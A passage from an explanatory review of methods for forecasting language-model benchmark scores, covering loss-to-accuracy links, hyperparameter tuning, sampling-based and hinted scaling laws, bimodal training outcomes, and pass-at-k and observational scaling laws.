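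The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of training text. To separate the two, Springer and colleagues trained small models with 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule. The longer a model had trained, the more a parameter change of a given size raised its loss on ordinary text. When the researchers chose the best learning rate for each fine-tuning task, longer pre-training eventually worsened the loss on ordinary text for some tasks but not for others. The effect also depended on how strongly fine-tuning changed the parameters.

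Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, explain the damage with an approximation:

loss after the change ≈ loss before + ½ × (size of the change)² × curvature

The curvature measures how quickly the loss rises as the parameters move in the direction of the change. If one model has a loss of 3.45 and a curvature of 0.2, and another has a loss of 3.43 and a curvature of 1.0, a change of size 1 raises their losses to 3.55 and 3.93, so the model that was slightly better is now much worse. In the experiments the formula usually overestimated the damage, so it is more useful as a rough upper limit than as a prediction.

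To reduce the curvature, they used an existing training method that lowers the loss at both the current parameters and the worst nearby ones. Fine-tuning 60-million-parameter models on code raised their loss on ordinary text by 0.1 with this method and by 0.5 with standard training. The advantage remained when they compared models with the same pre-training loss, which directly tests whether equal loss means equal performance.

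The researchers then applied the method to the last part of OLMo-2-1B's training. The resulting model scored 42.9 on a set of benchmarks, and the standard one scored 43.2. After both were fine-tuned on mathematics problems, the new model had lost 31% less of its benchmark performance than the standard one. It also lost 40% less when the researchers stored its parameters with 4 bits each to save memory. The paper lists a music dataset, one of the four used for fine-tuning, as a success in its results section but reports no improvement on it in its conclusion.

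These findings qualify the claim that training settings do not matter. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the learning rate and its schedule did not change the relation between losses, but they tested models before fine-tuning. Watts and colleagues found that a higher learning rate or a shorter final decay phase produced better models after fine-tuning, even when it worsened the pre-training loss.

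These results are consistent with the idea that a model's current loss predicts its current score. In most of the small-scale experiments, the damage was itself a rise in the loss on ordinary text. But the loss before fine-tuning does not predict how good the model will be afterwards.

### Whether poor tuning is to blame

Some of the apparent irregularity in scaling could come from badly trained small models. Researchers have to choose *hyperparameters*, such as the learning rate, before training, which does not adjust them. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie and colleagues argue that small models are much more sensitive to these choices than larger ones, and that most researchers try too few combinations. Nicholas Lourie and Kyunghyun Cho co-wrote both this paper and the one that reported the 39%.

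They fitted a scaling law for loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million. The result depended on how many combinations of hyperparameters they tried at each size:

| Combinations per size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible law |
| 16 | Still too much noise for a reliable estimate |
| 64 | A clear law that extrapolates poorly |
| 256 | An accurate law |

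The researchers also found that good settings are rarer for smaller models. The share of random combinations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss was 7.9% at 4 million parameters and 28.1% at 134 million. With four random tries, the chance of at least one such result is about 28% for the smallest models and 73% for the larger ones. A brief search therefore leaves the small models further from their best, which makes the improvement with size look steeper than it is. With 64 tries, the chance is above 99% even for the smallest models, although 0.1 bits per character is a fairly wide margin.

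Even after careful tuning, when the researchers fitted the law to separate samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it. Estimates of the irreducible loss, which no amount of scaling would remove, also varied widely.

This is good evidence that poor tuning can spoil a forecast of loss. It does much less to explain the 39%, because Lourie, Hu and Cho plotted scores against loss, not compute. A badly tuned model has a higher loss than it should. If equal loss means equal performance, its score is lower by the amount the curve predicts, so the model stays on the curve. Poor tuning could move it off the curve only if models with equal loss can perform differently, which is the point in dispute.

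Lourie and colleagues say they assume the link between loss and capability, citing *LLMs on the Line*, and they check it only in one case study. They compared two ways of arranging a model's layers and found that accuracy followed a common trend on several tasks. They picked tasks on which small models already show some ability, such as ARC-Easy, so the check leaves out the tasks most likely to behave irregularly. They also accept that the link does not hold when the training data change.

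A developer choosing between two architectures does not need to know what score a given loss will bring. If both architectures follow the same curve from loss to score, the one that reaches each loss with less compute is the better choice, even if the curve has an awkward shape. A developer who has to predict the score itself still needs to know the curve.

### An experiment with matched losses

Testing the first assumption properly would require pairs of models that differ in size but have the same training data and loss, such as the one-billion and 300-million-parameter models in the earlier Chinchilla example. A researcher could train several copies of each with different random starting values, tune both sizes thoroughly, and test them on all 46 tasks with the same evaluation program and as many questions as possible. If scores differed no more between sizes than between copies of the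 same model, equal loss would mean equal performance on those tasks.

The researcher should also record the probability of every option. If models of the two sizes gave the correct options the same probabilities but had different accuracies, the difference would have to come from the probabilities they gave the incorrect options. A first attempt would be easier with the public checkpoints that Mayilvahanan and colleagues used, since it would only require also scoring the incorrect options.

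Testing the second assumption requires a held-out forecast on every task. The researcher would choose the formula and the acceptable error in advance, then fit the curve to models with higher losses. The researcher would then count the tasks on which the curve predicted the performance of models with lower losses to within that error, rather than judge the fit by looking at a plot.

A single loss is probably not enough to predict accuracy for models trained on different data, as the two Mamba models show. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) describes a formula that calculates accuracy from several validation losses, and reports a low error on all 14 benchmarks. Losses on several kinds of text could distinguish a model that is good at exam questions from one that is good at everyday common sense. However, a low fitting error does not show that the formula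 would work for a training mixture unlike those used to fit it.

Finally, the researcher could fine-tune the matched models in the same way and test them again. The results so far suggest that some pairs would perform differently after fine-tuning. Watts and colleagues consider it an open problem to find a measure that predicts this.

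## Whether a forecast is possible before models beat chance

A model may be improving at a benchmark even while its ordinary score stays at chance. Du and colleagues' models scored at chance on MMLU when their pre-training loss was above about 2.2. Researchers have tried to measure improvement that such scores miss by sampling a model thousands of times, fine-tuning it on the task, or giving it part of the solution.

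### What a score of zero shows

GSM8K's test set has 1,319 math word problems. If a model solves each one with probability p, the chance that it gets all of them wrong is (1 − p)^1319, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 0.23%. A score of zero therefore shows only that the success rate is probably below 0.23%, and models under that limit can still be very different.

A forecast depends heavily on how fast the odds of success grow with compute. Suppose a model trained with 10^20 FLOP has a true success rate of 0.1%. If the odds grow tenfold with every tenfold increase in compute, a model trained with 10^23 FLOP will solve half of the problems. If the odds only double each time, it will solve 0.8% of them. A score of zero at 10^20 FLOP is compatible with either growth rate.

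On a multiple-choice test, lucky guesses hide small improvements. Random guessing on ARC-Challenge's 1,172 questions, treated as four-option questions, averages 25%, with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. Reliably distinguishing a model that has learned just enough to score 26% from one that has learned nothing would take about 12,000 questions. The evaluator could look at the probabilities the model assigns to the options instead, but a rising probability for the correct option doesn't show when it will overtake the most probable incorrect one.

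### Sampling until the model succeeds

On tasks where the model writes out its answer, the evaluator can measure a tiny success rate by letting the model try many times. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one that built NeuNeu, call their version PassUntil in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. For each question, the model produces answers until one or two are correct, up to about 100,000 attempts. If it takes K attempts to get r correct answers, the estimated success rate is r/K.

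They expected this rate to follow

success rate ≈ exp(−c/N^α)

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are fitted constants. Taking logarithms twice turns the curve into a straight line:

log(−log(success rate)) = log c − α × log N

This has much the same form as the exact-match formula in the 2023 paper on emergent abilities, and it depends on a similar assumption, that the loss on every answer token falls at the same rate.

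To test the scaling law, the researchers trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and the other on a mixture of code and general text. They fitted the law to the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to forecast the performance of the largest. One version of the forecast fits a single line to the whole benchmark. The other fits each question separately and uses the loss on the correct answer for questions that the small models almost never solve.

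| Task and training text | Result of the 2.4-billion-parameter model | Forecast from one line | Forecast from separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, mixture | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, mixture | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie, mixture | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The abstract reports the best of these forecasts, which was off by 0.05% of the true value. The worst question-by-question forecast, for Emoji Movie, was off by 19%. Even so, forecasting a success rate of 0.35% at all is an achievement, since a single attempt at each question would usually give a score close to zero. However, the extrapolation was short, since the target model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit and about 2.6 times the compute.

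The estimate r/K is also biased upward at low success rates. It is the most likely value for a single question, but if the evaluator stops at the first success, a few early successes inflate the average over many questions. At a true rate of one in a thousand, the average would be about seven in a thousand. Stopping at the second success lowers the average to about twice the true rate. Hu and colleagues measured the target's result in the same way, so their forecasts could match it even if both were too high.

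Some tasks did not follow the straight line. On five of eight BIG-Bench tasks that test whether a model can pick up an unusual pattern from examples, success rates grew increasingly fast as the models got larger, so a line fitted to the small models would have underestimated the scores of larger ones. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes had no success in 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for solving a task, and that one that improves quickly with size takes over from the rest. They fitted a curve based on this idea to the results but did not use it to forecast. They call their check of the explanation superficial.

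PassUntil does not work when guessing can succeed. Sampling a letter from A to D many times would only estimate the choice probabilities, which the evaluation program can read directly, and a model with no knowledge would still be right a quarter of the time. The method therefore avoids the problem of incorrect options by using tasks that have none. It also needs a lot of computation, because at a success rate of one in 100,000, it takes about 100,000 attempts per question to observe one success.

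### Fine-tuning to bring the improvement forward

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that a model too weak to do a task from a few examples can often do it after fine-tuning on that task. With more fine-tuning data, even weaker models beat chance. This suggests that results from fine-tuned models could be used to estimate the point at which models would succeed without fine-tuning.

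1. They took checkpoints from the training of one model with 3 billion parameters, all of which did about as badly as guessing on the task.
2. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on different amounts of task data, down to a few hundred examples.
3. For each amount, they estimated the pre-training loss E at which accuracy starts to rise. The model was accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B, where L is the checkpoint's pre-training loss, B the accuracy before the rise, and A the slope after it.
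4. They described how E moves with the amount of data D by the formula E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C, fitting all the constants together.
5. They extended this formula down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The resulting E is the forecast of the loss threshold.

The researchers used larger models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, to find the true thresholds on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical. All four forecasts were within 0.1 of the true loss. The researchers then left out the later checkpoints to measure how early a forecast could succeed. On MMLU, they could predict the threshold from models with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to pass it. The factor was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

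An error of 0.1 in the loss matters because, in the earlier example with the Chinchilla constants, lowering the threshold by that much made the required model about four times as large for the same amount of training text. A forecast that barely meets the standard could therefore be off by about as much as it extrapolates. Many of the actual errors were much smaller than 0.1, but success also depended on the choice of checkpoints. On GSM8K, one forecast failed although another from weaker models had succeeded.

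Unlike PassUntil, the method works on multiple-choice benchmarks. It doesn't need a separate curve for each incorrect option, because fine-tuning changes the probabilities of all the options together and the forecaster only tracks when accuracy starts to rise. From the forecast, a developer would learn roughly when a model will begin to beat chance, but little about how well it will do after that. Snell and colleagues also confirmed Du and colleagues' finding that the late improvement on MMLU persists under a continuous metric, and found the same on CommonsenseQA.

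To demonstrate the method on a harder task, the researchers applied it to APPS, a set of programming problems on which Llama 2 models scored between 0.04% and 0.16%. They forecast that a Llama 2 model would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this forecast because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters.

### Giving the model part of the solution

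Fine-tuning changes the model. The most ambitious of the recent methods leaves the model alone and makes the benchmark easier by a controlled amount. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, measure how accuracy changes with a hint level H, where H = 0 is the original benchmark. They give hints in three ways:

- *Truncation* puts the first part of a worked solution in the prompt. At H = 0.3, the model sees the first 30% and has to finish the problem.
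- *Masking* shows the whole solution but hides a random selection of its words. At H = 0.3, the model sees 30% of the words.
- *Logit mixing* lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence each token of the answer.

The researchers remove the final answer from the worked solutions, so that the model cannot simply copy it.

Logits are the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. In logit mixing, the combined score of a token is the evaluated model's logit plus H times the teacher's. Suppose that only two tokens are possible, that the evaluated model gives the right one a logit of 1 and the wrong one a logit of 3, and that the teacher gives them 4 and 0. Without a hint, the right token has a probability of 12%. At H = 0.5, both tokens have a combined score of 3, so the probability is 50%, and at H = 1 it is 88%. (The example leaves out temperature,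 a setting that makes sampling more or less random.)

In most of the tests, accuracy rose smoothly as H increased, even for models that scored close to zero without hints. Larger models also generally stayed ahead of smaller ones at the same hint level. The researchers therefore fitted one formula to all the models and hint levels together:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute or of the number of parameters, σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^−z), and F is a floor for models that are still guessing. L and A are the lower and upper limits of the curve (L is not a loss here). The compute and hint terms are added inside σ, so a fixed increase in the hint level has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor, which is the same for every model.

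An invented example shows how this helps. Let F and L be 0 and A be 1, and suppose that raising H by 0.25 is worth exactly ten times more compute:

| Training compute | H = 0 | H = 0.25 | H = 0.5 | H = 0.75 | H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 FLOP | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.8% | 7.6% | 27% |
| 10^20 FLOP | 0.4% | 1.8% | 7.6% | 27% | 62% |
| 10^23 FLOP | 27% | 62% | 88% | 97% | 99% |

A forecaster who has only the first two rows sees scores in the H = 0 column that are hard to tell from zero. The other columns show that the 10^20 model needs 0.25 less of a hint to match the 10^19 model. If each of the next three tenfold increases in compute also replaces 0.25 of a hint, a 10^23 model without hints should match the 10^20 model at H = 0.75, which scores 27%. The forecast fails if the amount of hint replaced by a tenfold increase changes between 10^20 and 10^23.

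### How well the hinted forecasts did

The main test used Delphi, a series of openly available models made for studying scaling, with training budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. The largest model scored 25.9% on the GSM8K problems, while every model below 10^22 FLOP scored between 0.5% and 2%. The hinted law, using logit mixing and models of up to 10^20 FLOP, forecast the largest model's score to within three percentage points. A standard S-shaped curve fitted to the same models' ordinary scores was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when the fit included models of up to 10^22 FLOP.

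The standard curve's forecast is too low according to the abstract but too high according to the caption of the first figure. The two may refer to different fits, because the figure uses only the three smallest models, with 5,600 times less compute than the target. A curve fitted to scores near zero can easily miss in either direction.

A two-step law did no better on Delphi. When van Adrichem and colleagues fitted one to the small models alone, it predicted a score of almost zero at every scale, because the second step, which converts loss into accuracy, was still fitted to accuracies close to zero. According to the model card Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, Delphi's developers had avoided this problem by fitting the second step to stronger models from other organisations. A developer planning a model stronger than any public one cannot do this.

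The researchers also tested four families of post-trained models, which have been trained further to follow instructions or to reason. The benchmarks were AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. For these tests, they averaged the forecasts from truncation and masking. Across all their forecasts, including those for Delphi, the median error fell from 21 percentage points with the standard curve to 4.3 with hints.

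The standard curve is a weak baseline. From two small Qwen2.5 models, it predicted nearly 100% on AIME for a model that scored 12%. A forecast of zero would have been off by only 12 points. The hinted forecast was still much better, off by 3 points, but part of the fall in the median error reflects how badly an unconstrained curve can fail.

The choice of test cases also favours the method. Van Adrichem and colleagues excluded pairings of model family and benchmark from the main results if every model scored zero on the original benchmark or every model scored above zero. The first rule depends on the largest model's score, which a real forecaster would not know. It removes the cases where the correct forecast is no change, so the main results do not show how often the method would predict an improvement that does not happen.

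A hint is useful for forecasting only if it helps the better of two failing models more. Suppose the evaluator gives the model the right answer with probability H and otherwise lets it try as usual. Accuracy then rises smoothly with H, but all models that score zero without help have identical curves, so the results can't be used to tell them apart. Masking and truncation separate failing models, though imperfectly. On Delphi, when the target model had more than ten times the compute of the models in the fit, masking alone gave forecasts that were substantially too low and truncation alone gave forecasts that were substantially too high, so averaging the two cancels some of the error.

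### What hints require

Truncation and masking need a correct worked solution to every problem. For AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, the researchers got these from much stronger models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. They could use only 176 of the exam's 2,500 questions because they needed solutions and excluded questions with images or multiple-choice answers. People would have to write the solutions to problems that no existing model can solve.

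Logit mixing needs a teacher that is much better at the task than the evaluated model and uses the same tokenizer. For Delphi, the teacher was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the worked solution in its prompt. Good teachers were harder to find for the post-trained families. In the Qwen2.5 family, smaller models scored higher than larger ones at some hint levels because their next-token predictions were less confident, so the teacher changed their output more often.

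The tests also leave out multiple-choice benchmarks, where incorrect options matter, since none of the three benchmarks listed answer options in the version the researchers used. One could mask part of an explanation before a multiple-choice question and fit the same formula, with F set to the chance level. A hint might then help the model by ruling out one tempting option, which could make accuracy jump at a particular hint level instead of rising smoothly.

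Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, did include incorrect options in a similar method for coding agents, which repair software over many steps. Base models almost never complete such a task, however many attempts they get, because they cannot reliably issue the commands it requires. The researchers took successful repairs by frontier models and found the step at which the software first passed its tests. They then gave each base model everything up to that step and measured three things across ten models:

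| Measure at the decisive step | Rank correlation with the post-trained models' scores |
|---|---|
| Likelihood of the action that worked | 0.964 |
| Accuracy in choosing it over three actions that failed the tests | 0.903 |
| Share of tasks solved in at least one of 16 attempts | 0.988 |

Comparing the correct action with incorrect ones did not improve the ranking, but the gap between correlations of 0.903 and 0.964 means little with ten models and partly different tasks. These correlations show which base model is likely to be best after further training, but they do not predict its score.

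### When identical training runs split into two groups

All of these methods forecast a single score for a model of a given size, but near the point where an ability appears, models of the same size may score very differently. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small models to add numbers, using 200 random seeds for each size. The models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on numbers of 40 digits. At many sizes, the scores formed two groups, one low and one high, with few models in between.

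Suppose that failed runs score 5% and successful ones 95%, and that the share of successful runs rises from 40% to 60% between one size and the next. The average score rises moderately, from 41% to 59%, while the most common score jumps from 5% to 95%. No model scores near 41% or 59%, and someone who trains one model at each size might see a jump, no change or a fall. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in the addition models. The typical score jumped at a certain size, while the average and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

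Some runs also succeeded at sizes well below those at which most did. Some three-layer models could add the longer numbers, though no single-layer model could, however wide it was. On a counting task, average accuracy fell over a range of sizes because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful ones kept improving. With only one run per size, larger models could appear to get worse at the task, which may explain some of the irregular curves that Lourie, Hu and Cho found.

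A smoother metric did not merge the two groups. For addition, the researchers replaced exact-match accuracy with the highest loss on any token of the answer, and the scores still clustered. In the experiment where they reset the upper layers of small Qwen models 80 times, MMLU scores also still clustered when they replaced accuracy with loss. The theory that jumps come from the choice of metric therefore cannot explain these splits.

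When 10% of the further training data came from MMLU, the half-billion-parameter models split into two groups, one scoring near 0% and the other at or above 25%. Guessing on a four-option test would score about 25%, so the groups differed mainly in whether they had learned to answer in the required format. Differences in knowledge showed up within the better group. With over 20% MMLU data, or with a model three times as large, all the runs scored around chance or better.

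If large models behave the same way, a forecast near the threshold should have two parts: the probability that the training run succeeds, and the score if it does. In the example above, a forecast of 41% would be wrong by 36 or 54 points, even though it is exactly right on average. A single large run could not test a forecast of a 40% chance of success, since either outcome is compatible with it. Testing would require making such forecasts for many runs and checking whether about 40% of them succeeded, which is affordable only with small models.

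The forecasting studies do little to guard against this. Snell and colleagues drew the checkpoints for each forecast from one training run, so chance variation in that run affects them all. In the Delphi study, van Adrichem and colleagues found that using only the original seed at each budget raised the average error of the logit-mixing forecasts from 3.3 to 10.2 points. Ordinary noise could explain that increase without any split into two groups. But there was only one model at 10^23 FLOP, so nobody knows how far from 25.9% a second one would have scored.

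## How far these findings apply to frontier systems that write out their answers

Schaeffer and colleagues based their 2024 argument on multiple-choice tests of base models, scored by likelihood. The systems people now use have had much more training after pre-training, often reason at length, and write out their answers. Wrong answers can still determine these systems' scores, but only under some scoring methods, and much of the improvement in scores comes after pre-training.

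### Wrong answers without a list of options

Evaluators often score written answers with *pass-at-k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. An appendix to *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* contrasts it with multiple-choice accuracy. Pass-at-k varies continuously between 0 and 1, gives credit for any text that reaches the right answer, and is calculated without incorrect options.

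Wrong answers still take probability away from right ones. If a model solves a problem on 40% of attempts, its wrong answers share the other 60%. Pass-at-k does not depend on how they share it, but other scoring rules do. One common rule, *self-consistency*, takes the most frequent answer from several attempts. Here are two invented models that are equally likely to be right on any one attempt:

| Wrong answers | One attempt | At least one right in five | Most frequent answer over many attempts |
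|---|---|---|---|
| Ten different ones at 6% each | 40% | 92% | right |
| One at 45%, the rest scattered | 40% | 92% | wrong |

The last column repeats the four-option example in which the correct option had a probability of 0.4, except that nobody listed the wrong answers in advance. A forecaster would have to find out what they are before fitting a curve to each. If the model always writes the most probable token, the probabilities of the alternatives matter in a similar way at every token, and a single changed token can alter the rest of the answer.

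Mistakes are also more likely to accumulate in long answers. The exact-match formula from the 2023 paper on emergent abilities describes this if steps replace tokens, but it is less reliable for models that reason at length, since they can correct earlier mistakes.

### Scores that change without a change in pre-training loss

In 2023, post-training seemed to matter little for exam scores. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the base GPT-4 model and the version trained on human feedback did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions.

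That changed with *reasoning models*, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before they answer. The training rewards attempts that reach a correct result. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1 on it, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released 25 days later, scores 139.7. At the recent pace of the best models, a gain of that size takes about half a year. DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3's base model, so both systems have the same pre-training loss.

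The same model can score differently depending on how much reasoning it does. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, tested GPT-6 Astra at several levels of reasoning effort and compared the cost per task with the score. Every level was on the cost frontier, meaning that no other tested system scored higher for less money, which implies that Astra's more expensive settings also scored higher than its cheaper ones. A forecast for such a system has to specify how much computation the system may use to answer, which cannot be determined from pre-training loss.

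Pre-training still matters, but its loss only partly predicts the results of later training. The experiments on over-training showed that models with similar losses can respond differently to fine-tuning.

### The GPT-4 forecast

OpenAI made one of the earliest public forecasts of written answers. Before GPT-4 finished training, its researchers registered predictions for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems on which a program passes if it gets through the tests. They extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, using

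−average of log(pass rate) = α / C^k

where C is training compute, α and k are fitted constants, and the average runs over a set of problems. (This k is an exponent, not a number of attempts.) They left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The published chart shows the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI reports that four of the other five went almost as well, and that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. It gives no numerical errors.

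The formula takes the log of the pass rate, so every model's pass rate on every problem must be above zero. OpenAI therefore restricted the fit to problems that every model solved at least once in many attempts. It assumed that the law also holds for the other problems but could not check this. The successful forecast is therefore weak evidence about problems that small models never solve, where a forecast would be most useful.

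An average of logarithms also differs from a benchmark score. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 1% of the time, its average pass rate is 45.5%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a pass rate of 9.5%. Grouping problems of similar difficulty brings the two figures closer. The report contains no forecast of GPT-4's overall HumanEval score, which was 67%.

OpenAI also published a case in which the trend was misleading. The Hindsight Neglect task asks whether a bet was worth making when luck gave it the opposite of the expected result. Accuracy fell as earlier models grew. Because the task has two possible answers, this means the wrong answer was becoming more likely relative to the right one. GPT-4 reversed the decline, though nothing in the smaller models' results indicated that this would happen.

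### Laws for the chance of solving a problem

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* adapts OpenAI's formula to pass-at-k and tests it on public models. The researchers used checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They drew at least 16,384 answers per problem from each checkpoint, around 900 million in all, and compared three laws:

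−log(pass-at-k) = E + A/C^α

−log(pass-at-k) = E + A/N^β + B/D^γ

−log(pass-at-k) = E + A × (−log G)^κ

N and D are again parameters and training tokens, and G is the average probability the model gives to a reference solution. The other constants are fitted separately for each law and each k. Pass-at-k cannot exceed e^−E, however large the model.

To test the laws, the researchers fitted them to cheaper checkpoints and predicted the finished 12-billion-parameter model, which took 2.16 × 10^22 FLOP. The results on GSM8K were:

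| Law | How close in compute the largest fitted checkpoint had to be | Held-out error in −log(pass-at-k) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Within about 100 times for k = 1 and k = 100, about 30 times for k = 10,000 | About 10% for k = 1 and k = 100, under 100% for k = 10,000 |
| Parameters and tokens | Within about 100 to 300 times | Similar, slightly lower for small k |
| Reference solutions | Constants stable from up to about 100,000 times less compute | Similar, slightly lower for small k and higher for large k |

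A 10% error in the logarithm of the success rate causes a larger relative error in the forecast when the success rate is low. If the true rate is 50%, the forecast would be between 47% and 54%, whereas for a true rate of 2% it would be between 1.4% and 3.0%.

The constants of the law based on reference solutions barely changed as the researchers added larger checkpoints, so it looks best suited to long-range forecasts, but its forecasts were no more accurate overall. It also takes the target's probability for the reference solutions as an input. The test appears to use the real value, which a developer would have to forecast too before training. The law also lost its stability advantage on MATH, where the exponent κ was stable over a factor of only 100 in compute, compared with 1,000 for the compute law's exponent.

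More attempts made performance rise faster with compute. On GSM8K, α rose from about 0.12 to 0.38 as the number of attempts, k, grew, and E fell from about 2 to zero. At the smallest k, an E of 2 implies that no amount of compute would take these models above about 14%. The law with parameters and tokens starts from an E of 3.87, which implies a limit of about 2%. The researchers prove that the two limits should be equal if the second law is exact and developers always split compute optimally between parameters and tokens. The large gap between them is a good reason not to extend either curve far. Lucky guesses are also a problem at very large k, because GSM8K answers are numbers and a model could guess one correctly in 10,000 attempts.

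The Pythia forecasts worked over a much smaller range than OpenAI's factor of 1,000. The researchers suggest that selecting or grouping problems, as OpenAI did, may help. They studied only one family of base models, so their results don't show how reinforcement learning would change the curves. The hinted scaling laws, which also forecast a GSM8K score, covered some post-trained families.

### Adding the length of the prompt

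A model's written answers also depend on what it reads first. Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, model the score as a product:

score = [1 − exp(−A × (C/C₀)^α)] × [1 − exp(−B × (n/n₀)^β)] × σ(n_max − n)

Here n is the length of the prompt and n_max the longest input the model can handle. The first two factors rise towards one with more compute and a longer prompt. The product form means that extra examples help little if the model is too weak to use them. The last factor is an S-shaped function that drops to zero when the prompt is too long. (The paper prints the difference the other way round, which would reward excessive length under the usual definition of σ.)

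The researchers fitted this to 12 versions of Llama 2 with 7 or 13 billion parameters, using 65,500 test questions and up to 511 worked examples in each prompt. The average error on these models was 1.0 point for arithmetic, 3.7 for common sense and 0.7 for translation, with all scores on a scale of 0 to 100. They then tried the formula on five other models. A positive number means that the model did better than predicted:

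| Held-out model | Compute relative to the largest fitted model | Arithmetic | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.16 | +6.6 | +26.0 | +5.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.25 | +5.7 | +0.8 | −5.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.6 | +6.9 | +5.1 | +1.7 |
| Llama-2-70B | 5.4 | −0.2 | −3.1 | −2.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 13 | +2.4 | −9.9 | −5.4 |
| Average size of error | | 4.4 | 9.0 | 4.2 |

The held-out models span a factor of about 83 in compute, although the paper describes this as generalisation across three orders of magnitude. The fitted models had only two clearly different amounts of compute, one about twice the other. Because A and C₀ affect the result only in combination, the compute factor effectively has two constants. Two amounts of compute are just enough to determine them, so the data cannot show whether the factor has the right shape.

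The errors were largest on common-sense questions, which come from multiple-choice benchmarks such as PIQA and HellaSwag. Incorrect options may contribute to these errors, but a simpler possible cause is that the formula does not account for guessing. Its prediction falls towards zero when there is little compute, but random guessing gets half of the two-option questions right.

The formula was better at predicting the effect of longer prompts. When Montgomery and colleagues fitted it only to prompts of up to 10,000 tokens, the average errors on longer ones were 1.7, 6.7 and 0.6 points. But n counts only the text the model receives, so the formula doesn't account for the reasoning the model writes, which can be far longer.

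### Forecasting one score from others

Developers of frontier systems often don't disclose their training compute and loss, and models from different developers get different results from the same compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) avoids both problems by starting from benchmark scores.

They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, then used principal component analysis to find the few weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. Three combinations explained about 97% of the variation. The first, which is roughly an overall average, explained nearly 80%. The second gives more weight to mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflects programming.

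Calling these combinations S₁, S₂ and S₃, the forecast for a new task is

score = σ(w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + b)

with the same weights for every family. Within a family, each combination rises with compute:

S_i = θ_i × log C + ν_i

The constants θ_i and ν_i differ between families, so the method allows for differences in how efficiently developers use compute. It can also express any model's ability as the compute Llama 2 would have needed to match it.

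Ruan and colleagues made several kinds of held-out forecast:

- They predicted scores on tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, fitting the law to 47 models with no more compute than Llama-2-7B and testing it on 30 larger ones. The forecasts were much more accurate than ones based on compute. For arithmetic they had to lower the cut-off to a quarter, because many of the smaller models were already nearly perfect.
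- They predicted how well models would act as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. They held out the top tenth of models, which meant GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 alone on the other. The forecasts were close, although the held-out models scored over 10 points higher than the ones in the fit.
- They predicted GSM8K scores with and without *chain of thought*, a prompt that makes the model write out its reasoning. The fitted curves showed a larger benefit for stronger models. Adding self-consistency over five attempts had a weaker trend.

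They also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions for the emergent tasks held up, which is stronger evidence than a test on models that already existed when the formulas were published.

Many of the eight benchmarks are multiple-choice, so the scores used for the forecast already reflect the effect of incorrect options. The method doesn't need to model those options separately, but it does need the new model's scores on the other benchmarks. Someone still planning a model would first have to predict S from compute, and a new training method could change θ and ν.

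### Trends over time

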